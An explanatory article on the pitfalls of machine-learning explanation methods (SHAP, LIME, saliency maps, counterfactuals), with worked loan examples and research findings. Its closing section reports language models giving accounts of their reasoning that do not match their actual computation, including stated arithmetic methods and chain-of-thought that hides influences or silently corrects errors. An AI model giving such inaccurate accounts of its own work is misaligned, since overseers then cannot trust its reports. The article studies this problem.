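# The risks of explaining machine-learning models: misleading explanations, mismatched model states, level of detail and computing cost

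## What explanation methods do and where they can go wrong

Machine-learning models inform decisions in lending, hiring, medicine and criminal justice. Many are so complex that nobody, including the people who built them, can trace how they get from input to output. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for making such outputs understandable to people. This goal is older than today's models. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, already had an explanation component, as Martens, Shmueli and colleagues note in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2026). MYCIN ran on hand-written rules, so it could list the ones behind a diagnosis, whereas a neural network contains no such list.

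An explanation method takes a model and an input and returns an account of why the model gave its output. The account may be a set of numbers, a coloured map laid over a photograph, or a sentence. Most methods also need settings, and many need random draws or a set of reference examples, all of which affect the result.

A good explanation can reveal a fault that doesn't show up in accuracy figures. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a program that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. Their explanation of one prediction showed that the program had relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

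### A second system beside the model

Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. For a complex model, they use an "explanation model", which is any interpretable approximation of the original. A post hoc explanation is an approximation of this kind, which a separate procedure computes after the fact because nobody can read the model directly. Martens and colleagues find some irony in dealing with one complex system by adding another. The added system has its own assumptions and errors, and it can fail even when the model works perfectly.

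Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, list three conditions that must all hold: the model must predict accurately, the explainer must give a faithful account that meets the user's need, and the user must understand the account and use it properly. Meeting one condition does not guarantee the others. For example, a faithful explanation may persuade someone to accept a wrong prediction, and a bad explanation may lead a user to distrust a correct one.

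### A loan model and its attributions

A very small model is enough to show how the main methods work. A lender computes

score = 0.5 × income − debt

with both amounts in thousands, and approves anyone who scores 12 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 scores 20 − 10 = 10, and the lender refuses the loan.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. SHAP, the family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced, takes these numbers from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The features are the players here and the output is the payout. Features join one at a time, in every possible order, and each feature's value is the average change in the output at the moment it joins. In symbols, for feature *i* out of the set *F* of all features:

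$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*S* runs over every set of features that excludes *i*. *v(S)* is the model's average output when the features in *S* keep the applicant's values and the others take values from a background dataset, the reference examples SHAP uses for comparison. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

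Suppose that the lender's background dataset has a mean income of 30 and a mean debt of 8. With no feature known, the average score is 15 − 8 = 7. Fixing income at 40 raises it to 20 − 8 = 12, fixing only debt at 10 lowers it to 15 − 10 = 5, and fixing both gives the applicant's 10. Income therefore adds 5 if it joins first (from 7 to 12) and 5 if it joins second (from 5 to 10). Debt takes off 2 either way. The order makes no difference because the model is linear, and for such models the long formula shrinks to

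$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

that is, the feature's weight times the gap between its value and its background mean. Income gets 0.5 × (40 − 30) = +5 and debt gets −1 × (10 − 8) = −2. Together they make +3, which is the gap between the applicant's 10 and the mean score of 7. Shapley values always add up in this way, whatever the model, and Lundberg and Lee call the property local accuracy.

Averaging over orders matters when features interact, because a feature's contribution then depends on which features were added before it. For example, a model might award 6 points only to applicants who have both a steady job and a guarantor. If one of these applicants is compared with background cases who have neither, whichever feature is added second contributes all 6 points, so the average over the two orders gives each feature 3. The number of feature sets to consider doubles with each additional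 feature in the model, so practical methods estimate the values from a sample.

The numbers for the refused applicant are correct but easy to misread. They explain the difference between 10 and the average of 7, but the lender refused because 10 is below 12. A higher income would have secured the loan, even though income's value of +5 could suggest that it didn't need to change. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* also warns that a positive value does not mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction. A Shapley value compares a case with a reference group, so a different group would give different numbers.

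There are two ways to fill in the features that have not yet joined. The "interventional" approach draws their values from the background without regard to the features already fixed, and the short formula applies in this case. The "observational" approach uses values that usually accompany the fixed ones. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues tried both on a linear model that predicted five-year mortality from health-survey data. The observational approach gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use, because it correlated with features that the model did use. The researchers recommend the interventional approach for a loan applicant, who needs to know about the bank's actual model, and the observational one for a biologist looking for genes that matter in nature.

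Their loan experiment supports the same conclusion, though its result was almost certain in advance. They moved applicants' features to the average one by one, following the ranking from each set of attributions, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. Their model was a logistic regression, in which the log odds of default are linear in the features. Moving a feature to its average therefore subtracts exactly its interventional attribution from the log odds. The experiment confirms that the attribution describes the model, but it doesn't show whether a real applicant could make those changes.

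### LIME, saliency maps and counterfactuals

LIME, the method Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup posts, fits a simple model to the complex model's answers on altered copies of one input. For a text it deletes words at random; for an image it greys out patches. It runs the complex model on each altered copy and then looks for the linear function *g* that makes this sum small:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

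Here *f(z)* is the complex model's output on the altered copy *z*, and *z′* is a list of ones and zeros recording which words or patches remain. *D* measures the distance between *z* and the original input *x*. Closer copies get more weight, and the width σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. A cap on the number of words or patches keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a faithful explanation of this form may not exist. If the model's output curves sharply even close to the input, no straight line fits it. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to a colour spread over the whole picture, which no selection of patches can express.

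A saliency map is an attribution for images that shows which pixels or regions mattered most. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from the linear case, where the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and that function's weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. The map shows the magnitudes of these derivatives. Such maps tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM, which the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) presents alongside them, uses a late layer of the network instead. It weights that layer's feature maps by their average gradients, sums them and keeps the positive part. The resulting heatmap is coarser but contains more information about the class.

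The derivative of the loan model's score is 0.5 for income and −1 for debt, so debt looks twice as important. SHAP gave +5 for income and −2 for debt, which makes income look much more important. Both calculations are correct. The derivative measures how much the score would change if income or debt rose by one thousand, while the Shapley value measures how far this applicant's income or debt has moved the score from the average. A reader can't tell from a single bar chart labelled "importance" which of the two it shows.

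A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant earning £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without having to learn how the algorithm works internally. A counterfactual given as advice on how to get a better decision is usually called recourse.

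The refused applicant has several counterfactuals. An income of 44 would reach the threshold, and so would a debt of 8, or an income of 42 together with a debt of 9. Which change is smallest depends on how one measures distance, and the smallest may not be the most useful, since some things are harder for a person to change than others. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several. They also note that a counterfactual describes only what the decision depends on and requires no knowledge of causes in the world. An income of 44 would satisfy the lender's formula, but this does not show that the applicant would then be more likely to repay.

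### Fidelity and stability

Fidelity, also called faithfulness, is how well an explanation matches what the model does. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes two broad ways of measuring it. If the explanation can produce predictions, as LIME's linear function can, one measures how far they differ from the model's over a set of inputs. For attributions, the usual test is to alter the features that the explanation ranks as important and measure how much the output changes. For example, setting the applicant's income to the mean of 30 lowers the score from 10 to 5, which matches the 5 points that SHAP assigned to income.

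Each such test involves choices about which inputs to compare, how to alter them and how to combine the results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing criteria sometimes rank the same explanations differently, so a fidelity figure means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. Readers also cannot judge fidelity by how convincing an explanation sounds. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this quality "plausibility" and points out that a fluent, persuasive explanation may fail to describe the computation that produced the output.

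Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone recomputes it or when the input changes slightly. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traces part of the uncertainty in LIME's results to its random sampling around the input, so two runs on the same applicant and model can give different explanations.

An explanation can be stable without being faithful, or faithful without being stable. A program that prints "income +5, debt −2" for every applicant is perfectly stable, but someone with an income of 20 and a debt of 4 should get −5 and +4. Now suppose the lender deducts a further 6 points whenever debt exceeds 10. Two almost identical applicants, with debts of 10 and 10.1, then have correct attributions for debt that differ by 6.1 points. More generally, Bove and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation has to change steeply wherever the model's behaviour does.

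*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that checking whether explanations hold up under small changes should help to identify the faithful ones. A theorem in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) partly supports this. If an explanation varies much more than the model does around an input, its largest error near that input cannot be small. Such variation is therefore a warning sign, but a stable explanation can still be unfaithful, as the program with one answer for everybody shows.

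### From the model to the reader

Martens and colleagues list seven root causes of bad explanations and illustrate each with a case from credit scoring.

| Root cause | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Unfaithful | The explanation names employment stability, which the model does not use |
| Irrelevant | It lists every available feature, though most had no effect on the decision |
| Unstable | Two SHAP runs with different random seeds give different sets of "important" features |
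| Incoherent | A lay applicant receives a SHAP explanation as the reason for a refusal |
| Revealing | A counterfactual naming an income of $3,000 gives away the bank's internal threshold |
| Unnecessary | The applicant gets the top 100 features, when $200 more income would have been enough |
| Cherry-picked | The bank shows a counterfactual about income, job tenure and loan size, and withholds the one about gender |

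Martens and colleagues list seven harms: wrong decisions, failure to adopt a useful AI system, breaches of privacy, leaks of intellectual property, manipulation, unfair decisions, and resources wasted on explanations that nobody needed. Each harm can have several causes, and some causes can lead to more than one harm. They argue for this list from the literature and their own experience as researchers and practitioners, and most of their cases are illustrations rather than documented events. The list shows what can happen but not yet how often, and they call for studies of how frequent and how severe each cause and harm is.

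An explanation can go wrong before the method runs, if a person or program chooses the wrong model or input to explain. A model state is everything that determined the output: weights, numerical precision, preprocessing, settings and decision rules. Suppose the lender has cut the weight on income from 0.5 to 0.4 since last month's refusal. If it explains that refusal with the new version, income gets +4 instead of +5. The calculation is correct for the new version, but the old one produced the decision. The table doesn't list this state mismatch separately, but it would count as a form of unfaithfulness. It is easy to overlook because the system that made the decision usually includes more than the model, such as the business rules, guard rails and blacklists that Martens and colleagues mention. If a blacklist caused the refusal, no attribution of the score will show it.

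An explanation method can produce a misleading account through a poor approximation or unlucky sampling. The provider can also mislead by choosing among several correct explanations. A bank that discards every counterfactual mentioning gender hides an unlawful practice, even if it never shows an applicant a false statement. Martens and colleagues also describe an autonomous-vehicle maker that blames an accident on poor road conditions and leaves out the car's delayed braking. Testing the fidelity of each published explanation would not catch this, because the deception lies in which explanations the provider selects.

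Explanations can also go wrong by giving readers too much detail or the wrong kind. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit officer who receives SHAP values for 20 features, cannot interpret them, and ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending. They also imagine a judge who throws out a plea agreement because an explanation lists unstable employment and a criminal record, even though the model predicted a low risk of reoffending. Precise explanations can also be misused. If a card company tells customers which patterns triggered a fraud alert, fraudsters can learn which patterns to avoid.

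Explanations can be expensive to compute because each one may require many runs of the model. In another illustration, a card company explains all of its 100 million daily transactions, including those it never flagged. At one cent each, it spends a million dollars a day on explanations that customers do not want. The company could reduce this cost by taking fewer samples per explanation, but Shapley estimates would then vary more from one run to the next.

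## Explanations that do not describe the model

Besides using too few samples, a method can misdescribe the model by fitting a shape that the model does not have, or by querying it on inputs that never occur in practice. The resulting explanation looks like any other, so the reader gets no warning.

### A straight line through a bent model

LIME's linear function is a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complex one near a single input. The lender in the earlier example deducts a further 6 points whenever debt exceeds 10. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 9 scores 11. To explain this score, a procedure like LIME might try five debts around 9.

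| Debt | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Best straight line | 14.2 | 12.0 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 5.4 |

If all five data points count equally, the line falls by 2.2 points for each extra thousand of debt. The model subtracts 1 point per thousand, plus a one-time 6 points when debt passes 10 thousand, so it has no slope of 2.2 anywhere. The line still accounts for 77% of the variation in the five scores, which many readers would accept as a decent fit.

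Fitting the line to a narrower neighbourhood, with debts between 8 and 10 only, gives a slope of exactly −1 and a perfect fit, but the line does not show the drop that begins just above 10. An applicant considering borrowing another two thousand needs to know about that drop. What the reader learns therefore depends on the width of the neighbourhood, and no single line can describe both the gentle slope and the drop.

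A linear fit can also miss an effect entirely. A model might give people 10 points for using 50% of their credit limit, 9 for 40% or 60%, and 6 for 30% or 70%. For someone at 50%, the best line is flat, so credit use gets a weight of zero even though a change in either direction would lower the score. Showing the quality of the fit next to the weights would reveal this case, because the line explains none of the variation, but it would not reveal the first case.

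### Applicants who could not exist

SHAP and LIME both run the model on altered inputs, some of which are impossible. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe one cause in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. A category such as occupation often enters a model as a row of yes/no columns, only one of which can be "yes". A method that alters the columns separately can create a person with several occupations at once. Hwang and colleagues avoid this by altering the original category before converting it into columns. Each feature then has a valid value, but the combination can still be impossible, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment taken from another person's record.

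Such inputs matter because a model's answers to them affect the explanation, even if they never affect a real decision. Suppose the lender also records income tax, which is always exactly 20% of income, and compare two models:

A = 0.5 × income − debt

B = −1.5 × income + 10 × tax − debt

For every real applicant, 10 × tax equals 2 × income, so the two models give identical scores, but SHAP explains them differently. With a background mean of 30 for income and 6 for tax, an applicant who earns 40 and pays 8 in tax gets +5 for income under model A. Under model B, the same applicant gets −1.5 × 10 = −15 for income and 10 × 2 = +20 for tax. A reader of the second explanation would think that the lender penalises high earners, although people who earn more get better scores.

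The −15 correctly describes B's formula, but it shows what would happen if income rose while tax stayed the same, which cannot happen to an applicant. This is a drawback of the interventional approach. The observational approach would avoid such combinations but might credit features the model does not use.

### Saliency maps of untrained networks

A saliency map for a photograph of a bird usually highlights the bird, which makes the map look right. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what the model has learned. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones and computed the maps again. A network with random weights cannot recognise birds, so a map that depends on the learned weights should change a great deal. They randomised the layers cumulatively, starting at the output, in one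 version of the test and only a single layer in another.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation maps did not change on any network or dataset. This method computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Combining it with Grad-CAM produced maps that didn't change either. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no model or training data, and it produced strikingly similar pictures.

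Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel by its gradient. The other, Integrated Gradients, multiplies each pixel's difference from a baseline image by the average gradient along the path from that baseline. With both, the outline of the bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of pixels stayed similar to the original if they ignored the signs of the pixels' scores, but if they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

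Multiplying each pixel by the model's weight for it can produce a picture that comes mostly from the image. For example, if an image's four pixels are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the model's weights are 0.3, −0.7, 0.5 and −0.2, the products are 0, 0, 0.5 and −0.2. Random weights of −0.4, 0.1, −0.6 and 0.3 give 0, 0, −0.6 and 0.3. The third pixel now counts against the class instead of for it, and the fourth counts for it instead of against it. But a map of magnitudes still shows the same two bright pixels on a dark background, because zero times any weight is zero.

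Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks matched more than 95% of those labels. These networks had memorised their examples and did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and an observer could find the result plausible.

A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), weakens the case against guided backpropagation. If a picture contains only one object, a map may highlight it whether or not the map depends on the model. The paper therefore used images with more than one object and trained separate models to classify different objects in the same image. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed this test. The paper accepts that nobody should use a saliency method whose maps are independent of the model, and disputes only which methods fail. Passing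 shows only that a map depends on the model, not that the map is correct, and nobody has a set of correct maps to compare it with.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

An attribution can follow its definition exactly and still not answer the reader's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear, a large class that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness is the adding-up property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

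Suppose a user wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score, and has only the attribution to go by. Any rule for deciding has a specificity (how reliably it keeps the starting hypothesis when that is true) and a sensitivity (how reliably it rejects the hypothesis when that is false). Bilodeau and colleagues take the worst case over all models in the class and prove that

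$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Rejecting the hypothesis at random with probability τ, without using the attribution, gives a sensitivity of τ and a specificity of 1 − τ. This already reaches this limit, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than random guessing.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the baseline income is 30 thousand and the applicant's is 40 thousand. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 40 minus the score at 30. In one model, the score might rise steadily from 5 points at 30 to 10 points at 40, and keep rising. In another, it might rise from 5 points at 30 to 12 at 38, then fall by 1 point per thousand, so that it is also 10 at 40. Both models attribute +5 to income, but a raise would increase the applicant's score under the first and lower it under the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove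 that for any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both. Their proof assumes that the baseline includes cases outside the applicant's neighbourhood and that the class of models is flexible enough to behave differently between that neighbourhood and those cases, as neural networks of moderate size are.

A value of zero therefore does not prove that a feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

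The theorem covers the worst case, so it does not show how often attributions mislead on models that people actually train. It does not apply to linear models, where attributions describe the model's behaviour exactly, or to the plain gradient for sufficiently small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases. For simple random models of the form *axⁿ* − *x*, they calculate that a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time.

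They then ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, using ten neural networks per dataset. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded the model's output, and checked whether the attribution could have predicted it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method was roughly as good as guessing, but that test was harsh because it treated single pixels as features, while people read saliency maps by regions.

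Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters within a distance δ, one can try *n* random values in that range. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where ε is the smallest change in output that counts and *L* is the steepest slope the model can have. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five queries detect an effect 92% of the time. If *L* is 20, a similar result takes more than a hundred. The number also grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, and ten features at *L* = 1 already need roughly 20,000 queries.

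### One decision, several explanations

A person who asks twice why a model made a decision may get two different answers. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a neural network gave an applicant in the German Credit dataset a 94% probability of being a bad risk. They explained this prediction five times with the same SHAP estimator, drawing a new background dataset of 100 people each time.

| Feature | Median attribution | Range over five runs | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
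|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

The model and its prediction were the same in all five runs, but no feature ranked in the top three in more than three of them, and one pair of runs had no top-three feature in common.

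Small errors are enough to cause this when attributions lie close together. Suppose two features have true attributions of 0.20 and 0.18, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The estimated gap between them then has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of √(0.03² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.042. The features swap places whenever the gap falls below zero, which happens with probability

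$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.02}{0.042}\right) \approx 0.32$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. So the wrong feature comes first in about 32% of runs, and two people who each run the method once get opposite orders about 43% of the time. Four times as many samples halve the errors and cut the swaps to about 17%. To get them down to 5% takes about twelve times the original number, which may cost more than the setting allows. Real estimates usually share samples, so their errors are not fully independent and the exact figures will differ.

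Hwang and colleagues measured how common such changes are, using four datasets of 392 to 45,960 people and five types of model. They explained every test case five times and compared all ten pairs of runs. The least stable model was FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. With randomly drawn backgrounds, its top three features differed in 28% of the comparisons on German Credit, 30% on a diabetes dataset, 24% on census incomes and 49% on Give Me Some Credit, a set of 45,000 borrowers. The numerical distance between explanations almost never exceeded the study's threshold, so these explanations would have passed a stability check based only on distance.

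The most important feature usually stayed the same on the two small datasets, differing in about 4% to 6% of comparisons, but on Give Me Some Credit it differed in 43%. Feature rankings were unstable even for very confident predictions. The applicant in the table is an extreme case; for the median German Credit applicant, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs. The researchers could not control all the randomness inside the SHAP software, so the different backgrounds may not account for all the variation.

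A larger background helps. With 1,600 people instead of 100, the figure for Give Me Some Credit fell from 49% to 19%. Another remedy replaces the random draw with 100 typical cases that a clustering algorithm computes from the training data. This makes the explanations much more consistent across repeated runs, but they can be consistently wrong. For decision trees on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of these explanations had a different top three from an explanation that used the full training data, compared with 6% for random backgrounds. Hwang and colleagues note that a compressed background defines a slightly different quantity. One could therefore say that the clustered result measures that other quantity precisely, but a borrower who sees only the ranking would not know about the difference.

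Retraining a model with a new random seed can also change its explanations, and on the two small datasets this usually changed them more than the randomness in SHAP did. These changes may be genuine, since retraining produces a different model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that correlated features make such changes unavoidable. If two equally good models rely on two features in opposite orders, any shared ranking that puts one feature ahead of the other must be wrong for one of the models. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging SHAP values over 25 or more models and declaring a tie where the order is unclear. The average gives a steadier picture of what the data support, but it doesn't explain the individual model used to refuse someone a loan.

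### Disagreement between methods

Different methods can give conflicting results even when none of them contains an error. Bove and colleagues attribute this to the task, which has no single solution. LIME and SHAP start from different assumptions, and two programs may implement the same method differently. Settings unknown to the user can also change the result. In user studies that Bove and colleagues review, such conflicts confused people, and some responded by trusting the more popular method.

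Changing the background can reverse an explanation. Compared with average applicants, the refused applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 got +5 for income and −2 for debt. If the lender instead compares the same person with approved applicants, who have an average income of 46 and an average debt of 7, income gets 0.5 × (40 − 46) = −3 and debt also gets −3. Income counted in the applicant's favour in the first comparison, but it makes up half of the shortfall in the second. Both explanations are right, and the second is probably more useful to someone who wants to know why the loan was refused.

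*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. It recommends that researchers report the baseline and their other choices alongside the numbers, because an attribution without them is underdetermined. This would let readers see why two explanations differ, though a lay applicant would still need help choosing between them. The freedom to make these choices also allows a provider to select or falsify explanations so that an unfair model looks fair.

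### Scores for reliability

Several researchers have tried to express stability as a single number. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose an Explanation Reliability Index in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*. They make small, harmless changes to an input, a model or a dataset and measure how far the explanation moves on average. If this average movement is Δ, the index is

$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta}$$

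An explanation that never changes scores 1 on the index. Separate versions of the index cover noise in the input, duplicated features, updates to the model, shifts in the data and changes over time. The version for duplicated features tests, for example, whether an explanation treats a height given in both inches and centimetres as one piece of information. Sengupta and colleagues applied the index to brain recordings, movement data from phones, Norwegian electricity demand and small photographs, and found that SHAP and gradient-based methods were often unstable.

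The index depends on how one measures movement. An average movement of 0.05 gives an index of 0.95. Expressing the same attributions as percentages raises the movement to 5 and lowers the index to 0.17. Scores are therefore comparable only if they are computed with the same scale and the same changes.

A high score also does not show that an explanation is correct, since a method that gave every applicant the same explanation would score a perfect 1 when the input changes. Statistical measures of dependence, such as mutual information, were among the most reliable in these experiments, but they describe a whole dataset and so hardly change when one input does. Sengupta and colleagues describe them as reference baselines that do not explain individual predictions, and say that their index should complement tests of faithfulness, not replace them.

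For an individual decision, showing the spread directly may be more informative. Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting how often each feature ranks in the top three over several runs, as in the table above. Readers can then see that four features are practically tied, which they could not tell from an index of 0.95.

### Testing fidelity by removal

A removal test of fidelity needs a point of comparison. If removing the three top-ranked features changes the output far more than removing three at random, the ranking reflects something that the model uses. Most models cannot run with a gap in the input, so the tester has to replace the removed features with something else, such as an average value or a grey patch, and the result depends on that choice.

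Replacing part of an input to measure its importance can introduce an effect of its own. If a classifier was trained on photographs without grey squares, covering a region with one may change the output because the square is unfamiliar, as well as because the region is hidden. Part of the measured change then does not reflect the region's importance.

A removal test can also repeat the explanation's mistake. Model B scores applicants as −1.5 × income + 10 × tax − debt, so an applicant with an income of 40, tax of 8 and debt of 10 scores 10. Setting income to the average of 30 and leaving tax at 8 raises the score to 25. This 15-point rise matches SHAP's value of −15 for income, but the test and the explanation agree only because both use an applicant whose tax does not fit their income.

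Correct explanations can also fail the test. Suppose a model gives 6 points to anyone who has a steady job or a guarantor. If an applicant has both and the background cases have neither, SHAP attributes 3 points to each feature. Removing either feature alone changes nothing, because the other is enough to earn the 6 points. Someone who tests one feature at a time would conclude that both attributions are wrong, but removing the two together takes away all 6 points.

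Some testers retrain the model after removing the features, so that the altered inputs resemble its training data. But the retrained model can compensate for a missing feature by relying more on a correlated one. The test then shows whether the data contain a substitute for that feature, not whether the original model used it.

A good score on such metrics does not guarantee that a method depends on the model at all. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out that some methods that failed the randomisation tests had done better than others on other metrics. This can happen because a map of edges often outlines the main object, and covering that object will worsen almost any classifier's performance. A tester can guard against this by running the same removal test on the output of an edge detector. If a saliency method does no better than the edge detector,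 the test is not evidence that the method reveals anything about the model.

### Readable models instead

All these problems arise from using a second procedure to describe the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and instead use models that are readable by design, such as short lists of rules or simple point scores. She rejected the common assumption that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data whose features have a clear meaning.

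In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that explaining a black box with a second model is paradoxical. If the second model matched the first completely, the first would no longer be a black box, and nobody would need the explanation. The second model must therefore differ from the first, so either it is unfaithful or nobody knows how faithful it is. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, arguing that a complete explanation could replace the model. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, which doesn't require an account of how the system works inside.

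The paradox is convincing for explanations offered as a stand-in for the whole model, but less so for limited claims. The statement "With an income of 44, the lender would have approved the loan" describes very little of the model, but running the model once more shows whether it is true. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly think that interpretability is achievable once people state precisely what they want to know and choose a method that answers that question.

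Afroogh and colleagues also accept that post hoc tools are useful for debugging. A developer can treat an explanation as a lead and check it. In the newsgroup classifier, for example, a count of the training examples confirmed the lead about the word "Posting", and the count would have been equally good evidence if the lead had been a guess. An applicant who receives a letter with three reasons for a refusal cannot make such a check, so the same explanation is riskier for the applicant, even if the applicant understands it correctly.

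Readable models also have limits. They are harder to apply to images, because a rule about the brightness of one pixel doesn't make sense to people the way a rule about income makes sense to a loan officer. They also have difficulty with correlated features. Lasso, a method for fitting short linear formulas, tends to keep one of two correlated features and drop the other, and with slightly different training data it may keep the other one. Caraker and colleagues treat Lasso as the most extreme case of the problem they describe. The formula still shows exactly how the model works, but a feature it leaves out may matter in the world.

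The case for readable models is probably strongest in lending. The data consist of a few meaningful features, and as Chung and colleagues point out, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific principal reasons for a refusal. A lender that uses a short point score can take these reasons directly from the model, but one that uses a black box has to estimate them, and a second estimate may produce a different main reason.

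## Explanations of language models

A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can therefore explain its own output in fluent sentences, without a separate program such as SHAP. Researchers can instead explain the output by describing the activity inside the network. Either kind of explanation may not match the computation that produced the output.

### Why the text can differ from the computation

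To choose each token, a language model passes the text so far through a stack of layers, which carry out many calculations in parallel. If a user asks why it gave an answer, the model runs again on a text containing the question, the answer and the new request. Nothing ensures that the resulting explanation describes the earlier calculations. The model learned to write explanations from examples in its training data, so it can produce one that fits the answer regardless of how it calculated that answer.

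Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found such a mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They traced the internal steps the model used to add 36 and 59. One pathway estimated that the total was near 92. Another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to look up that the total ends in 5. Together these gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, so checking the arithmetic in the explanation would not reveal that the model had used a different one.

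Chain-of-thought reasoning, which a model writes before its answer, is more plausible as an explanation because the model computes the answer from a text that includes this reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) confirms that the reasoning can affect the answer. Three models normally included an expected item in over 99% of their answers, but often omitted it after the researchers inserted a hint into the reasoning.

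The answer can also depend on the question directly, through calculations that never appear in the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that writes "144 = 12 × 12" while finding the square root of 144. If someone deletes that step, the model still answers 12, perhaps because it has memorised the fact. They also describe models that correct errors silently. For a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12, a model might write that the longest side is 16, then use the correct length of 13 in the next line and give the correct perimeter of 30. A reader who followed the written steps would get 33.

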